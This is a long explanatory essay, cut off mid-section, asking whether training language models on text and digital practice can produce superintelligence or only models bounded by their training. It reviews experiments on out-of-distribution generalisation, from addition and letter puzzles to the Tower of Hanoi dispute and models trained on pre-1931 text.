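# Can training language models on text produce one superintelligent model, or only useful models bounded by their training?

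## What is the claim, and what do its terms mean?

Large language models (LLMs) are neural networks that developers train to predict text and then, usually, to carry out tasks. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on them. Each generation has handled more kinds of work than the one before, partly because developers trained it on more kinds of work. Researchers disagree about where this will lead. Some expect superintelligence, a system that greatly outperforms the best humans in virtually every cognitive domain. Others expect models that improve at the tasks they are trained on, and at closely related ones, but stay unreliable elsewhere no matter how many tasks developers add to the training. Both sides use terms like "general" and "out of distribution" loosely, which makes the dispute harder to settle.

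### How a language model learns

An LLM handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first and broadest stage, the model works through a very large body of text and code. At each position it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that fix how strongly its units influence one another, so as to lower the loss:

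L(θ) = −(1/T) · Σₜ log p_θ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here T is the number of tokens, xₜ is the token at position t, and p_θ is the probability that a model with weights θ assigns to that token given all the tokens before it. A position adds 0.69 to the sum if the model gave the correct token a probability of one half, and 4.6 if it gave it a probability of one in a hundred.

The formula does not mention tasks. But one can sort the tokens by the task they belong to (translating, adding, closing a bracket in a program), and the loss becomes a weighted average:

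L(θ) = w₁L₁(θ) + w₂L₂(θ) + w₃L₃(θ) + …

Each w is the share of training tokens that a task takes up, and each L is the average loss on those tokens. Rare tasks therefore get little weight. A task that never occurs in the training data has no term, so any ability the model has at it comes from what it learned for other tasks. That ability can be large, and the two camps disagree mostly about how large it can get.

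After pretraining, developers usually add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model attempts tasks in an environment, which is a simulated setting with a scoring rule. An automatic check, such as a unit test or a proof checker, accepts or rejects each result, and training makes the accepted attempts more likely. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, a July 2026 survey of researchers looking for alternatives to LLMs, compares this stage to a gym, after which the weights no longer change.

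A model with frozen weights can still learn within a conversation. A user can paste in the rules of an invented card game, and the model may play it passably. This is called in-context learning. It changes no weights, and the skill is lost once the text leaves the prompt. Continual learning would be lasting learning from experience after deployment. In-context learning can also require long prompts. One commenter on the forum post *Jeremy Howard is bearish on LLMs* described writing very long ones because the model needs enough detail to distinguish the wanted trick from the many similar tricks that somebody else might have wanted.

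### Two ways of leaving the training distribution

The training distribution is the range of inputs and tasks a model trained on, and how often each occurred. People use "out of distribution" for two different kinds of task, those that training never included and those it included so rarely that the model had little chance to learn them.

Suppose a researcher trains a small model on a million sums of numbers with one to five digits, and only 700 of the sums involve five-digit numbers. The researcher first tests the model on five-digit sums. There are about 8 billion ordered pairs of five-digit numbers, so 48,213 + 90,377 is almost certainly new to the model. But the model has trained on 700 sums involving five-digit numbers, so if it fails, it may have had too few examples to learn how to add the fifth column. The researcher then tests six-digit sums, which require adding two digits in the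 sixth column. The model never did this in training, where the sixth place of an answer held at most a 1 carried over from the fifth.

A child who has learned column addition can use the same procedure for longer sums. The procedure has 200 local cases (ten digits times ten digits, with or without a carry), and shorter sums can supply all of them. So if the model fails at six digits, the reason is not that six-digit sums require a rule that shorter sums lack.

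Experiments have come close to this set-up. In *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers*, Jelassi, Wu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks on sums of up to five digits. They drew the second number evenly from everything below 100,000, so five-digit numbers were common and the experiment matches only the never-seen half of the example. All the networks reached 100% on five digits. On six digits, networks that encoded each digit's absolute position got between 1.8% and 3.1% right. Networks that encoded how far apart two digits stood got between 91% and 100%, and the best of them scored 98% at fifteen digits before falling to about 21% or less at twenty. Jelassi and colleagues explain that a network using absolute positions has to learn the rules of addition separately for every place.

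These networks produced the whole answer at once, unlike an LLM. *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs* (Shintani, 2026) trained a tiny next-token model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, and it got 92% of them right. When the same sums were written with an extra leading zero, so that 49+07 became 049+007, accuracy fell to 0.08%. Including both layouts in training raised accuracy on the new layout to 44%, but the model still failed on true three-digit sums because it treated the hundreds place as a flag for whether a carry had arrived, not as a digit. This is a smaller-scale version of what happens in the sixth column of the worked example.

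A few training examples can help a model considerably on a task it rarely sees. *Carrying over algorithm in transformers* (2024) reports that mixing 100 six-digit sums into about 150,000 three-digit ones, the same 0.07% as in the worked example, helped a model extend its carrying procedure to six digits. This worked much less well in the decoder-only design that LLMs use, where 500 examples raised six-digit accuracy only to 59% and three-digit accuracy fell. Full-sized language models also have trouble with rare tasks. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) predicted that LLMs would do worse on them than on common tasks of equal complexity. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), a follow-up on OpenAI's early reasoning model o1, found almost no gap on easy items (100% accuracy for a common way of forming acronyms and 99.9% for a rare one), but the gap reappeared on some tasks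 when the examples were hard enough to push o1's accuracy well below 100%.

Whether an input counts as "never seen" depends on how the network encodes it as well as on the training data. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus gave a still-useful definition in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism* (1998), which treats every input as a list of yes-or-no features. An input lies inside the "training space" if each of its feature values appeared somewhere in training, even if the combination is new, and outside it if any value never appeared. In one of his examples, the task is to copy strings of five 0s and 1s, and every training string ends in 0. People who saw the examples predicted that 11111 would come out as 11111, but Marcus argued that the standard networks of the day could not learn to do this because a final 1 had never occurred in training. On this definition, the same sum can be inside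 or outside the training space depending on its encoding. This fits the later addition results rather well, since a code for "position six" is a new feature value, while a code for "one place to the left" has already appeared in training.

For a commercial LLM, nobody outside the developer can list the training data, let alone its features. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) concedes that truly out-of-distribution data are hard to define for such models, and its experiments start instead with a model trained from scratch on children's stories without typing errors, which is then given text with typing errors. If "inside the distribution" includes anything one could form by recombining everything people have written, it is unclear what would fall outside, and a sceptic can explain any failure afterwards by saying that the task must have been outside the distribution. A commenter on *Jeremy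 Howard is bearish on LLMs* raised this fair objection. The claim is meaningful only if its defenders say in advance which tasks are unfamiliar and how badly models will do on them.

### Superintelligence, and what falls short of it

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect that far surpasses even the most capable people in "practically every field". He counted social skills and wisdom among these fields, as well as creative work in science. A later wording replaces "practically every field" with "virtually all domains of interest". IEEE's *Hyper intelligence* points out that "virtually all" is meant to exclude systems that beat people only in a limited set of tasks.

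Many such bounded systems exist. Morris and colleagues proposed a grid called "Levels of AGI" (artificial general intelligence), which rates systems by how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they handle. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces the grid. In its narrow column, the chess program Stockfish and the protein-structure program AlphaFold are at the top level, which means they outperform all humans. At the same level in the general column, the grid lists artificial superintelligence as "not yet achieved". Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected that the original grid allowed only "narrow" or "general", and replaced these with five degrees of generality, which *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes.

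That objection matters for LLMs, which fit neither column. Three kinds of system need separating:

- A broadly useful model does many kinds of work well enough to be worth using, without necessarily beating the best people at any of them.
- A model that is superhuman in some domains beats the best people there and may be mediocre elsewhere.
- A superintelligence beats them by a wide margin nearly everywhere.

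A model can be useful if its average performance across domains is high, but a superintelligence must perform well even in its weakest domain. Adding new types of task to training can repeatedly raise the average without improving the weakest domain, so a series of impressive results does not settle whether this training can produce superintelligence. The best models of 2026 already belong in the middle group. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), lists AI achievements from that year, including a proof that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can blow up in finite time, and the translation of a 500,000-line program into another language in under two weeks. The report sets a higher bar for superintelligence than Bostrom did, requiring it to outperform large organisations of people and not just the best individuals.

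### What "text-only" covers

"Training on text" has at least three meanings, and the claim gets harder to defend as the meaning widens.

In the narrow sense, "text" means written language, such as books, web pages and transcripts. A sceptic about models trained only on text in this sense can point to everything people know but never write down. Yann LeCun's argument for learning from video and action instead is mostly an objection of this kind. But the leading models no longer train only on written language. They also train on code and pictures, and by trial and error.

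More broadly, text can mean any sequence of tokens. Program code is already such a sequence. Software can turn an image into one by cutting it into patches and converting each patch into a token, and it can convert sound in a similar way. The model is still trained to predict what comes next, but this definition includes much of what the narrow one leaves out.

In its widest sense, "text" means everything an LLM can practise on a computer. The model writes commands, a machine runs them, and the model reads the result. This includes simulated offices, games, theorem provers, markets with artificial traders, and any other environment that someone can build and score. It excludes practice that needs a body, real institutions, or years of waiting to find out whether a decision was right.

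The widest reading of the claim, which covers every kind of digital practice, is the one worth testing. If more practice of every kind still leaves a model short of superintelligence, then so does more practice of the narrower kinds. If the claim holds only for books and web pages, it has little bearing on the systems that companies are now training.

### The argument, premise by premise

With the terms fixed, the sceptical argument runs as follows.

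1. A model's skill at a task follows from how much it practised that task or close relatives of it.
2. Training on more task types widens what the model has practised, but does not make its learning more general.
3. Superintelligence needs competence at tasks for which no practice was available.

Therefore, training on more task types will not produce superintelligence.

The argument can be pictured as a map on which each practised task is a point, with a circle around it showing how far the model's skill extends. Under premise 1, the model is competent only inside the circles. Under premise 2, the circles do not grow as points are added. Under premise 3, a superintelligence must cover some territory that no feasible set of circles will reach. The conclusion holds if all three premises are true, but not if the circles grow with the number of points or can cover all the territory a superintelligence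 needs.

The first two premises are false if read strictly. Jelassi and colleagues trained networks on five-digit addition, and the networks could then add fifteen-digit numbers, so a skill can extend well beyond the training examples when the encoding suits the task. *Extrapolation by Association* (2025) found that models trained only on addition failed on numbers longer than those in their training, but that models trained at the same time on longer examples of related tasks could add longer numbers too. In that case, a wider range of tasks did extend the skill. The defensible version is that the radius grows slowly, or only towards closely related tasks, and remains small compared with the distances that superintelligence requires. Addition is an easy case for both sides because everyone agrees on what a longer sum is.

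We can test premise 1 by looking at what controlled experiments show about unfamiliar tasks, and at how well models handle work outside the laboratory that they have not practised. In-context learning complicates the premise, because a model that can learn a new trade from a manual in its prompt has in a sense practised it. A sceptic then has to argue that such learning only works for tasks close to what the model already learned in training. Two related questions are whether human text limits how good models can get even at practised skills, and whether it leaves out knowledge that cannot be learned by reading.

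The direct test of premise 2 is whether practice on more kinds of task builds general ability. An indirect test is whether a model's scores on unrelated tests rise together. If they do, a shared ability may be improving, but developers would produce the same pattern by adding practice in every area at once.

People who hold this view argue least for premise 3, though more depends on it than they tend to admit. In the discussion under *Jeremy Howard is bearish on LLMs*, one commenter defended it by arguing that people built language, science and a global economy from scratch over thousands of years, and that nothing in the experience of people in 30,000 BC contained microchips. Another replied that people also do poorly outside their own training distribution. In this commenter's account, most discoveries combine a few existing ideas, which is why several groups so often make the same discovery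 at nearly the same time, and people get far from the familiar only by many small steps. If that is right, a system with enough practised skills and a way of keeping what it learns might not need to make a leap. The mathematical proofs of 2026 bear on this, as does the wider question of whether enough practised skills could add up to superintelligence.

Even if the argument is sound, an LLM with all the limits its premises describe might still help build a more general successor. Inventing better learning algorithms is itself a task, and models can be trained on parts of it. Whether language models could help in this way is a separate question.

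### Who has held the claim, and who denies it

The claim is older than LLMs. In 1998, Marcus made it about the neural networks then popular in psychology, including Jeffrey Elman's, which learned to predict the next word of a sentence. He limited his conclusion to such networks "as currently conceived" and allowed that a design with built-in machinery for symbols and variables might not have the same limits. His conclusion was not a theorem about transformers, the architecture of today's LLMs, which appeared in 2017. Marcus still holds the broader view, however. In February 2026, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argued in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that high scores on well-known tasks, and even correct solutions to open problems in mathematics, are not evidence of general intelligence.

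Jeremy Howard, who taught the fast.ai course and helped to develop language-model pretraining in 2018, said that current LLMs are not a path to superintelligence, and that they fail at simple graph-colouring and stacking problems unless these resemble something in training (quoted in Willison 2023). *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, a 2024 survey of the debate, also relied on puzzles about rearranging blocks. Later that year its author added a note that OpenAI's o1-preview did much better on them, even in disguised form, and that readers should think it more likely that LLMs can reason generally. Howard restated his claim in March 2026 with a different example. By then a model was typing perhaps 90% of his code, but when he asked for a design that nobody had produced many times before, he got one that was only superficially similar. He also granted that nobody knows where the limit lies,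 because the training data are so vast and can be combined in so many ways.

In 2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave a more guarded version in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They pointed out that scaling laws forecast how well a model predicts the next word, not which new abilities will appear. They called the evidence on whether models can extrapolate beyond their training data incomplete, but leaned towards the view that they can't. If models learn only the tasks in their training data, more data stops helping once it covers every task it ever will. They were questioning whether scaling alone would produce human-level AGI, an easier goal than superintelligence. At about the same time, François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles to test reasoning on novel problems, argued that LLMs match patterns and cannot reason in general.

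Thane Ruthenis applied the claim to reinforcement learning. *A Bear Case* (2025) predicts that such training will make LLMs reliable tools in fixed environments, but that they will fail outside them. Ruthenis still held this view in 2026, after that year's mathematical proofs, but by then expected the same methods to far exceed human level wherever a machine can check the answer. The current argument is therefore only that this superhuman skill won't extend to everything else.

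On the other side, Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that continued scaling could plausibly produce models able to do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told an interviewer in 2026 that AGI would arrive within a couple of years. According to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, he expected it to be "jagged", far better at some tasks than at others, but with a floor high enough for almost any intellectual task done on a computer. His prediction directly contradicts premise 2 or premise 3, though a model with such a floor would not yet be superhuman at every task. Genewein and colleagues treat scaling as only one of four possible routes from AGI to superintelligence, alongside new paradigms, large collectives of agents and recursive improvement, and they leave open whether the current paradigm will run into limits by the end of the decade.

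Others dispute what people infer from the claim more than the claim itself. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, from May 2026, grants for the sake of argument that LLMs can never become AGI and considers how large an advance would be needed instead. The steps that led to today's models, from the transformer in 2017 to chain-of-thought reasoning in 2024, came only a few years apart. If the missing advance is about as large as one of those steps, sceptics could be right about LLMs and something more general could still arrive soon.

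## What do controlled experiments show about unfamiliar tasks?

The sceptical claim is hard to test on a commercial LLM because the training data is unknown, so a sceptic can always say that a failure fell outside it and a success inside it. In the argument over Jeremy Howard's March 2026 interview, one critic noted that "out of distribution" can just as easily be defined to favour the other side. A long input has so many features that it nearly always differs from every training example in some of them. On a strict geometric reading, then, almost everything a model does is extrapolation, and its everyday successes already refute Howard.

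The critics also had a rival explanation for the failures, which was that a model may do badly on someone's research problem because the prompt leaves out most of what that person knows about it. The participant who wrote very long prompts reported that, with enough context, the model came close to their own level. In daily use, it is hard to tell whether a model failed from lack of context or lack of practice. Someone else suggested looking for the smallest step outside the training data that a model fails to take, instead of using grand examples such as inventing a new theory.

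Experimenters who make the training data themselves can say before the test what will be unfamiliar to the network and in what respect, which answers the objection. They invent a small world, train a network from scratch on part of it and test it on the rest. The drawback is that the networks are small and the worlds are simple.

### Recombining practised steps

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, used letter strings to study chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. They defined two operations. "Rotate" replaces each letter with the one 13 places further on, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. "Shift" moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. Each task applies two operations in a row, and the model has to write the string after each one.

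The networks got 100% of the chains exactly right on the pairs of operations they were trained on. Networks trained on three of the four possible pairs and tested on the fourth, two shifts in a row, got 0.01%. They always wrote the correct string after the first shift, but almost always got the final answer wrong. In training, a first shift had always been followed by a rotation, and the errors are consistent with the networks rotating instead of shifting again. A further test supports this explanation. Networks trained only on rotating then shifting were tested on shifting then rotating. Their final answers were all correct, but their intermediate strings were all wrong. These two operations give the same result in either order, so a network can reach the right answer by applying them in the old order instead of the one it was given.

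Networks trained on four-letter strings also failed on strings of three or five letters, and tended to add or drop letters to give four-letter answers. But they quickly learned the missing kind of task when only about 0.015% of the examples in a further round of training showed it.

Zhao and colleagues support their reading with a theorem:

R_test ≤ R_train + 2BΔ + B·√(log(1/δ) / 2n)

Here R_test is the expected loss on the test tasks, R_train is the average loss on n training examples, B is the largest possible loss, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. Δ measures the distance between the two distributions, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they do not overlap. The formula only gives an upper bound on the test loss. When the test tasks never occur in training, Δ is 1 and the bound is at least twice the largest possible loss, so it rules nothing out. Even a network that had learned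 to shift letters perfectly would satisfy it. The evidence for the sceptical reading therefore comes from the experiments, where training on three of four possible tasks does little to favour a general way of combining operations, because memorising three procedures works just as well.

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, tested what happens when memorising gets harder. Their networks saw three tokens in the pattern ABA or ABB, then two new tokens, and had to add a third that completed the same pattern. After "dog cat cat, sun moon", the right answer is "moon". To check whether a network used an abstract version of the rule, Li and Webb averaged its internal activity over many ABA prompts and over many ABB prompts, then swapped one average for the other in the middle of a new prompt. If the network represents the rule separately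 from the words, the swap should change its answer to the one the other rule gives.

Li and Webb measured how often the answer flipped when each network first reached 95% accuracy. It never flipped with a vocabulary of 50 tokens, flipped 5% of the time with 100 tokens, and flipped nearly always with 500 or more. Adding rules also raised the rate. With 100 tokens, it rose from 5% with two rules to 95% with ten. Networks with small vocabularies did eventually develop the abstract mechanism, but only long after they had learned to do the task by other means.

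The difference also showed in behaviour. In one version, half of the tokens appeared only in role A during training and half only in role B, and the test reversed the roles. Networks with a small vocabulary failed, but those with a large vocabulary passed, even a plain network without the attention mechanism that defines a transformer. This test is close to Marcus's 1998 test with the unfamiliar final 1, but slightly easier, because these networks use the same code for a token in every position.

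So the sharp failure that Zhao and colleagues found seems to depend on how little variety their networks had seen. This counts against a strict version of premise 2, since more variety changed the kind of solution the networks learned. But the variety was in words and in patterns of one family, and the test stayed within that family, so these results don't suggest that ten token patterns would help a network with arithmetic.

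### New structures and longer inputs

Performance on unfamiliar tasks declines less steeply when the set of possible tasks is larger. Voigt, Habeck and Giesen (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, listed about seven million short programs, each a formula in one variable with at most six operations such as addition, sine or square root. They gave a network 1,000 pairs of inputs and outputs, and it had to write a program that reproduced them all. They measured the distance between programs in two ways, by the shapes of their graphs and by the structure of their code. They then trained networks on programs from the central 80% by one measure and tested them on the outer 20%.

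The networks got 13.1% right at the first attempt, whether the graphs were inside or outside the training region. Unfamiliar code structure, however, lowered first-attempt success from 18.8% to 13.0%, and success within ten attempts from 41.6% to 30.5%. The programs outside the training region may simply be harder, although a network trained on the full range did as well on a test of varied structures as on its other tests. The unfamiliar programs that the networks solved tended to be closer to a training example than the ones they failed. This fits the earlier map of circles around practised points, except that the circles extend further in some directions than in others.

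More varied training improved results on unfamiliar tests but worsened them on familiar ones. Networks trained on programs that varied in both respects got about 19% right on every test set, while those trained on programs that varied only in their graphs got 30.5% on their own kind of test and about 10% elsewhere. Larger networks did better throughout, but each further gain of the same size required multiplying the computing power, and the gap between scores on familiar and unfamiliar structures widened. Voigt and colleagues suspect that commercial models score above 90% on coding tests because their training data include examples close to almost every problem. The experiment makes this plausible but cannot confirm it, because its networks had only two to eight layers and wrote no intermediate reasoning.

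In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) studied the effect of input length on a wider range of tasks than addition. They trained small transformers on inputs of 8 to 32 symbols and tested them on inputs of up to 256. For each task they tried 27 designs with five random starts each, and counted the task as solved if at least one of the 135 networks stayed above 90% at every length, on a scale where guessing scores zero. By this generous standard, the networks solved six of sixteen tasks, including deciding whether most of the symbols in a string are 1s, and finding an earlier occurrence of a symbol and reporting what came after it. No network met the standard on chaining two such look-ups or on binary addition, and only one did on one of the bracket-matching tasks counted as solved.

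Some of these failures occurred even on the training examples, so unfamiliarity doesn't explain them. The networks failed at parity, the task of determining whether the number of 1s is odd or even. With eight symbols and 65,536 examples, training accuracy was between 50% and 59%. Anyone who tested such a network only on longer strings could wrongly conclude that it had learned the task but couldn't extrapolate.

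Altabaa and colleagues also checked seven mathematical theories of what transformers can do. The most successful, called C-RASP, treats a transformer as a program that moves information around only by counting earlier symbols. It was right about 13 of the 16 length results, while the theory based on threshold circuits, a standard class in complexity theory, was right about eight. It is therefore possible to predict such results in advance, which the sceptics in the argument over Howard's interview could not do. But C-RASP's predictions are based on the computation a task needs. They do not depend on the task's similarity to what the network has practised, which is what matters according to premise 1.

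### Accurate predictions without the law behind them

A network can also predict well on data like its training data and still lack what it would need on different data. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) turned Manhattan taxi rides into lists of turns and trained transformers to predict the next turn. The transformers chose a legal turn nearly 100% of the time and usually found the shortest route.

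A program can get a score like this without keeping track of the situation it is in. In a game where two players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 places deep, a program that picks columns at random, with no record of the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions. Vafa and colleagues therefore reconstructed the street map implied by the transformers' routes. This map had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist. The transformers' route-finding also broke down when the experimenters forced detours. The researchers concluded that the transformers were very far from having recovered the street map.

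Two years later, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the inside of one of these transformers and found a good map. They could reliably identify 99.6% of the intersections from its internal activity. When they edited its stored position, its next move fit the new position. Its errors came from losing track of where the taxi was. The transformer stores 4,516 intersections in a space so small that their codes overlap, so when the signal for the current intersection is weak, the signal for another can override it. The signal was weakest when a ride had already taken at least 60 moves and still had at least 20 to go. Only 0.1% of positions in training were like that, compared with 5.4% in the test that produced the bad map. Forced detours led to the same situation, and 25.6% of those rides included an illegal turn. Strengthening the position signal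 by hand restored much of the performance.

The sceptics were right that the transformer fails in unfamiliar situations, but wrong about the reason in this case. It had learned the structure of the city from lists of turns, but could not use that structure reliably on long rides. This looks more like a problem that further training could fix, although Beckmann and colleagues did not retrain the model to find out.

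A harder test is whether a network can learn a law that nobody has shown it. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on ten million simulated sequences of planets orbiting a sun. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions. They then trained it further on a small set of examples to predict the gravitational force on each planet. By Newton's law, this force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them, so a transformer that had learned the law should have needed few examples, but this one predicted the forces badly. The researchers searched for a formula that fitted its force predictions in each of five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, one of which depended on a single mass and not on distance. The same search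 produced Newton's law in every sample when they used the predictions of a comparison model that was given the true masses, positions and velocities.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to the way the positions were encoded. The original experiment divided each coordinate's range into 7,000 intervals, each with its own token, and the encoding didn't indicate which intervals were next to each other. They used plain numbers instead, added noise to the inputs during training, and varied how many past positions the transformer could use. With 100 past positions, its internal activity encoded the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly but the force only roughly. With only the last two, they could read the force from that activity with an R² of about 0.999, where 1 is a perfect fit.

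Newton's law needs exactly two positions to determine the next one, so the people who chose that setting already knew what kind of law they were looking for. Finding a force in the transformer's internal activity also does not show that the transformer would use it on a new problem, which was the test that Vafa and colleagues had set. The most important result for the wider question may be that the transformer given a longer history of positions, which fitted ellipses as Kepler did, made better predictions. Training rewards accurate prediction, so it does not favour the law where fitting a curve predicts better.

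### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

The best-known experiment of this kind comes from *The Illusion of Thinking*, published in June 2025 by Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple. The paper tested commercial reasoning models (LLMs trained to write out their reasoning at length before they answer) on four puzzles that could be made larger step by step. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a pile of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With n discs this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 7 for three discs and 1,023 for ten.

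On small puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, but neither kind could solve the large ones. As the puzzles approached the size at which the reasoning models failed, those models wrote less working, although they had room for more. Supplying the solution procedure in the prompt did not help. Performance also varied between puzzles in a way that size did not explain. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make around a hundred correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi, but went wrong after about four in a river-crossing puzzle that needs only eleven. The Apple researchers suggested that larger river-crossing puzzles are rare on the web.

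Marcus took the paper as support for his long-held view. He pointed out that ordinary computer programs have solved the Tower of Hanoi since the 1950s, but granted that people make mistakes on large versions.

The first reply to attract attention was a short comment by Alex Lawsen, who listed Claude Opus as first author and later described the piece as a joke that contained errors. Two of its points are correct. The Apple team had marked models as failing river-crossing puzzles that have no solution, those with six or more pairs of people and a boat that holds three. The full list of moves for fifteen discs has 32,767 entries, which exceeds the models' output limit, but models could write a short program that prints it. Marcus replied that eight discs take only 255 moves, well within the limit, and that Claude 3.7 Sonnet hardly ever solved that puzzle either.

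Errors that compound over many moves explain much of the collapse. A model that gets each move right with probability 0.999 completes 1,023 moves without an error about 36% of the time. At 0.99, it does so 0.003% of the time. A small loss of reliability on each move therefore causes a sharp drop in the score when only a perfect solution counts. Later in 2025, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues focused on the reliability of each move in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. They gave every move of a twenty-disc puzzle to a fresh call of a small model, told it the rule for choosing moves and settled each move by a vote among several answers. The system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. Other researchers let reasoning models run code, which also removed much of the difficulty.

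These results show that the Tower of Hanoi did not reveal a limit on which problems LLMs can solve. Marcus can still make the narrower claim that a model working alone executes a long procedure less reliably than a simple program does. The early mistakes in river crossing are better evidence for premise 1, because four moves are too few for small errors to accumulate. But nobody outside the developer could check how many such puzzles were in the model's training data.

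### Why one unfamiliar test may not predict another

Passing one unfamiliar test does not show that a model generalises. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues, 2025) studied this with language inference, where a model has to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Two families of models were fine-tuned on one collection of sentence pairs and tested on seven others, each compiled in a different way. OPT, a 30-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on the SNLI collection, got 86.0% right on one of the seven and 49.7% on another, where guessing would give 50%. Which model did better also depended on the test. OLMo 2, a 32-billion-parameter model with the same fine-tuning, beat OPT by 20 points on the test where OPT scored 49.7% and lost to it by 16 points on a third.

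Scores on unfamiliar tests often rise together during training because the model is getting better at the task. To remove this effect, Boglioni and colleagues predicted each unfamiliar score from the score on familiar data, then measured how far the actual score was above or below the prediction. Sometimes these differences rose and fell together for two tests, and sometimes one rose as the other fell. The same pair of tests could be positively related in one model and negatively related in another, and larger models showed no clearer pattern.

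A likely reason is that each collection differs from the training data in its own way. A model that relies on the words two sentences share will do well where that overlap correlates with the right answer, and badly on a collection built to remove that correlation. The experiment covers one task and models of up to 32 billion parameters, so it does not establish that frontier models are equally erratic. Still, the results mean that neither side can generalize from a single test. A model's failure on river crossings or success on reshuffled alphabets is weak evidence of how it will handle an unfamiliar legal problem.

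### From small networks to frontier models

Most of the networks in these experiments are thousands of times smaller than a commercial LLM and were trained on only one kind of task. Some evidence suggests that greater size alone does not remove the problem. Zhao and colleagues trained networks with between 62,000 and three billion parameters, and at every size performance dropped as the test moved away from the training tasks. The same happened when they fine-tuned two existing LLMs, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, on their letter puzzles. The fine-tuning result is weaker evidence about what pretraining achieves, because fine-tuning on a narrow set of puzzles can teach a narrow habit to a model that is capable of more.

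Altabaa and colleagues made the most direct comparison, because they tested five commercial and open LLMs as well as small transformers on their tasks. The LLMs received a description of each task and three solved examples, and had to answer without writing any reasoning. Small transformers learned to find the majority symbol in a long string and to fetch the item at a given position in a list, but the LLMs failed at both as the inputs grew. The LLMs could tell whether a list of connections contained a particular one, which the small transformers could not learn from final answers alone. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5 solved most of the tasks at up to 128 symbols, including many that no small transformer had solved, but not binary addition.

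That last result matters most for whether these findings carry over to frontier models. The theories and nearly all the small experiments concern a network that answers in one pass. A model that writes intermediate steps can break an unfamiliar task into parts that are each close to something it has practised. The networks that Zhao and colleagues trained wrote steps and still failed, but their training data contained almost nothing that could teach them that steps can be rearranged. A frontier model's training data includes examples of people rearranging steps in a very wide range of subjects.

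The small experiments are therefore a poor guide to how often frontier models fail. They are better at showing which kinds of unfamiliarity cause problems. New code structures hurt performance more than new behaviour does, and rare combinations of circumstances can disrupt a skill even when the model has the underlying knowledge. The experiments also show that a very small amount of the right practice can close a gap. This is useful to developers who want a useful product, but it does less to make superintelligence likely, because someone has to know which practice is missing, and nobody can supply examples from a field that does not exist yet.

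### Withholding a whole field

The strictest proposed test would train a large model on data with an undisputed gap. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, suggested training a model only on text written up to 1911 and seeing whether it could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. A variant would remove one field from modern training data, such as a branch of mathematics, and ask the model to rebuild it. Success would be very hard to explain as retrieval, but failure would be less informative, because almost every physicist alive in 1911 would also have failed. A fairer version would include many smaller discoveries of graded difficulty, and its designers would state beforehand how many a capable researcher should reach.

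People have begun to train models on old text on a small scale. Michael Hla trained one on writing from before 1900 and described to it some of the experiments that had puzzled physicists at the time. Some of its answers included the idea that light comes in definite quantities of energy, but Hla judged the model too small to reason properly. A few striking sentences among many are also weak evidence when the reader already knows the right answer.

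Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford built a larger one called talkie, with 13 billion parameters, from English text published before 1931, which cont
 no computer programming. Given examples of Python code in its prompt, talkie could write some very simple programs, most of them a single line or a small change to one of the examples. In one case, given a function that encodes a message with a shifted alphabet, it wrote the decoding function by changing a plus to a minus. This shows that talkie could generalize to an unfamiliar field, but only slightly. Models of the same size trained on the modern web did far better.

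It is hard to say how much of that shortfall comes from the missing field. A model trained on text from before 1931 is weaker in general, because far less of that text survives than the web now holds, and scanning errors spoil part of it. Leaks of later text make the shortfall smaller, and they can happen when a library files a modern edition, with its modern preface, under the date of the original. Removing a field from modern data would avoid the shortage of text but make the leaks worse. Calculus, for example, appears throughout physics, economics and engineering, and a filter strict enough to catch every trace of it would also remove much of what the model needs to reason about anything quantitative.

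## Does learning from human text hold a model to human level?

A model that handles unfamiliar tasks well could still be limited by the ability of the people who wrote its training text. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting what people write, and none of that text comes from anyone far above human ability. If this limits the model to human level, superhuman work is out of distribution even in subjects that the training data cover thoroughly.

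### The argument for a ceiling

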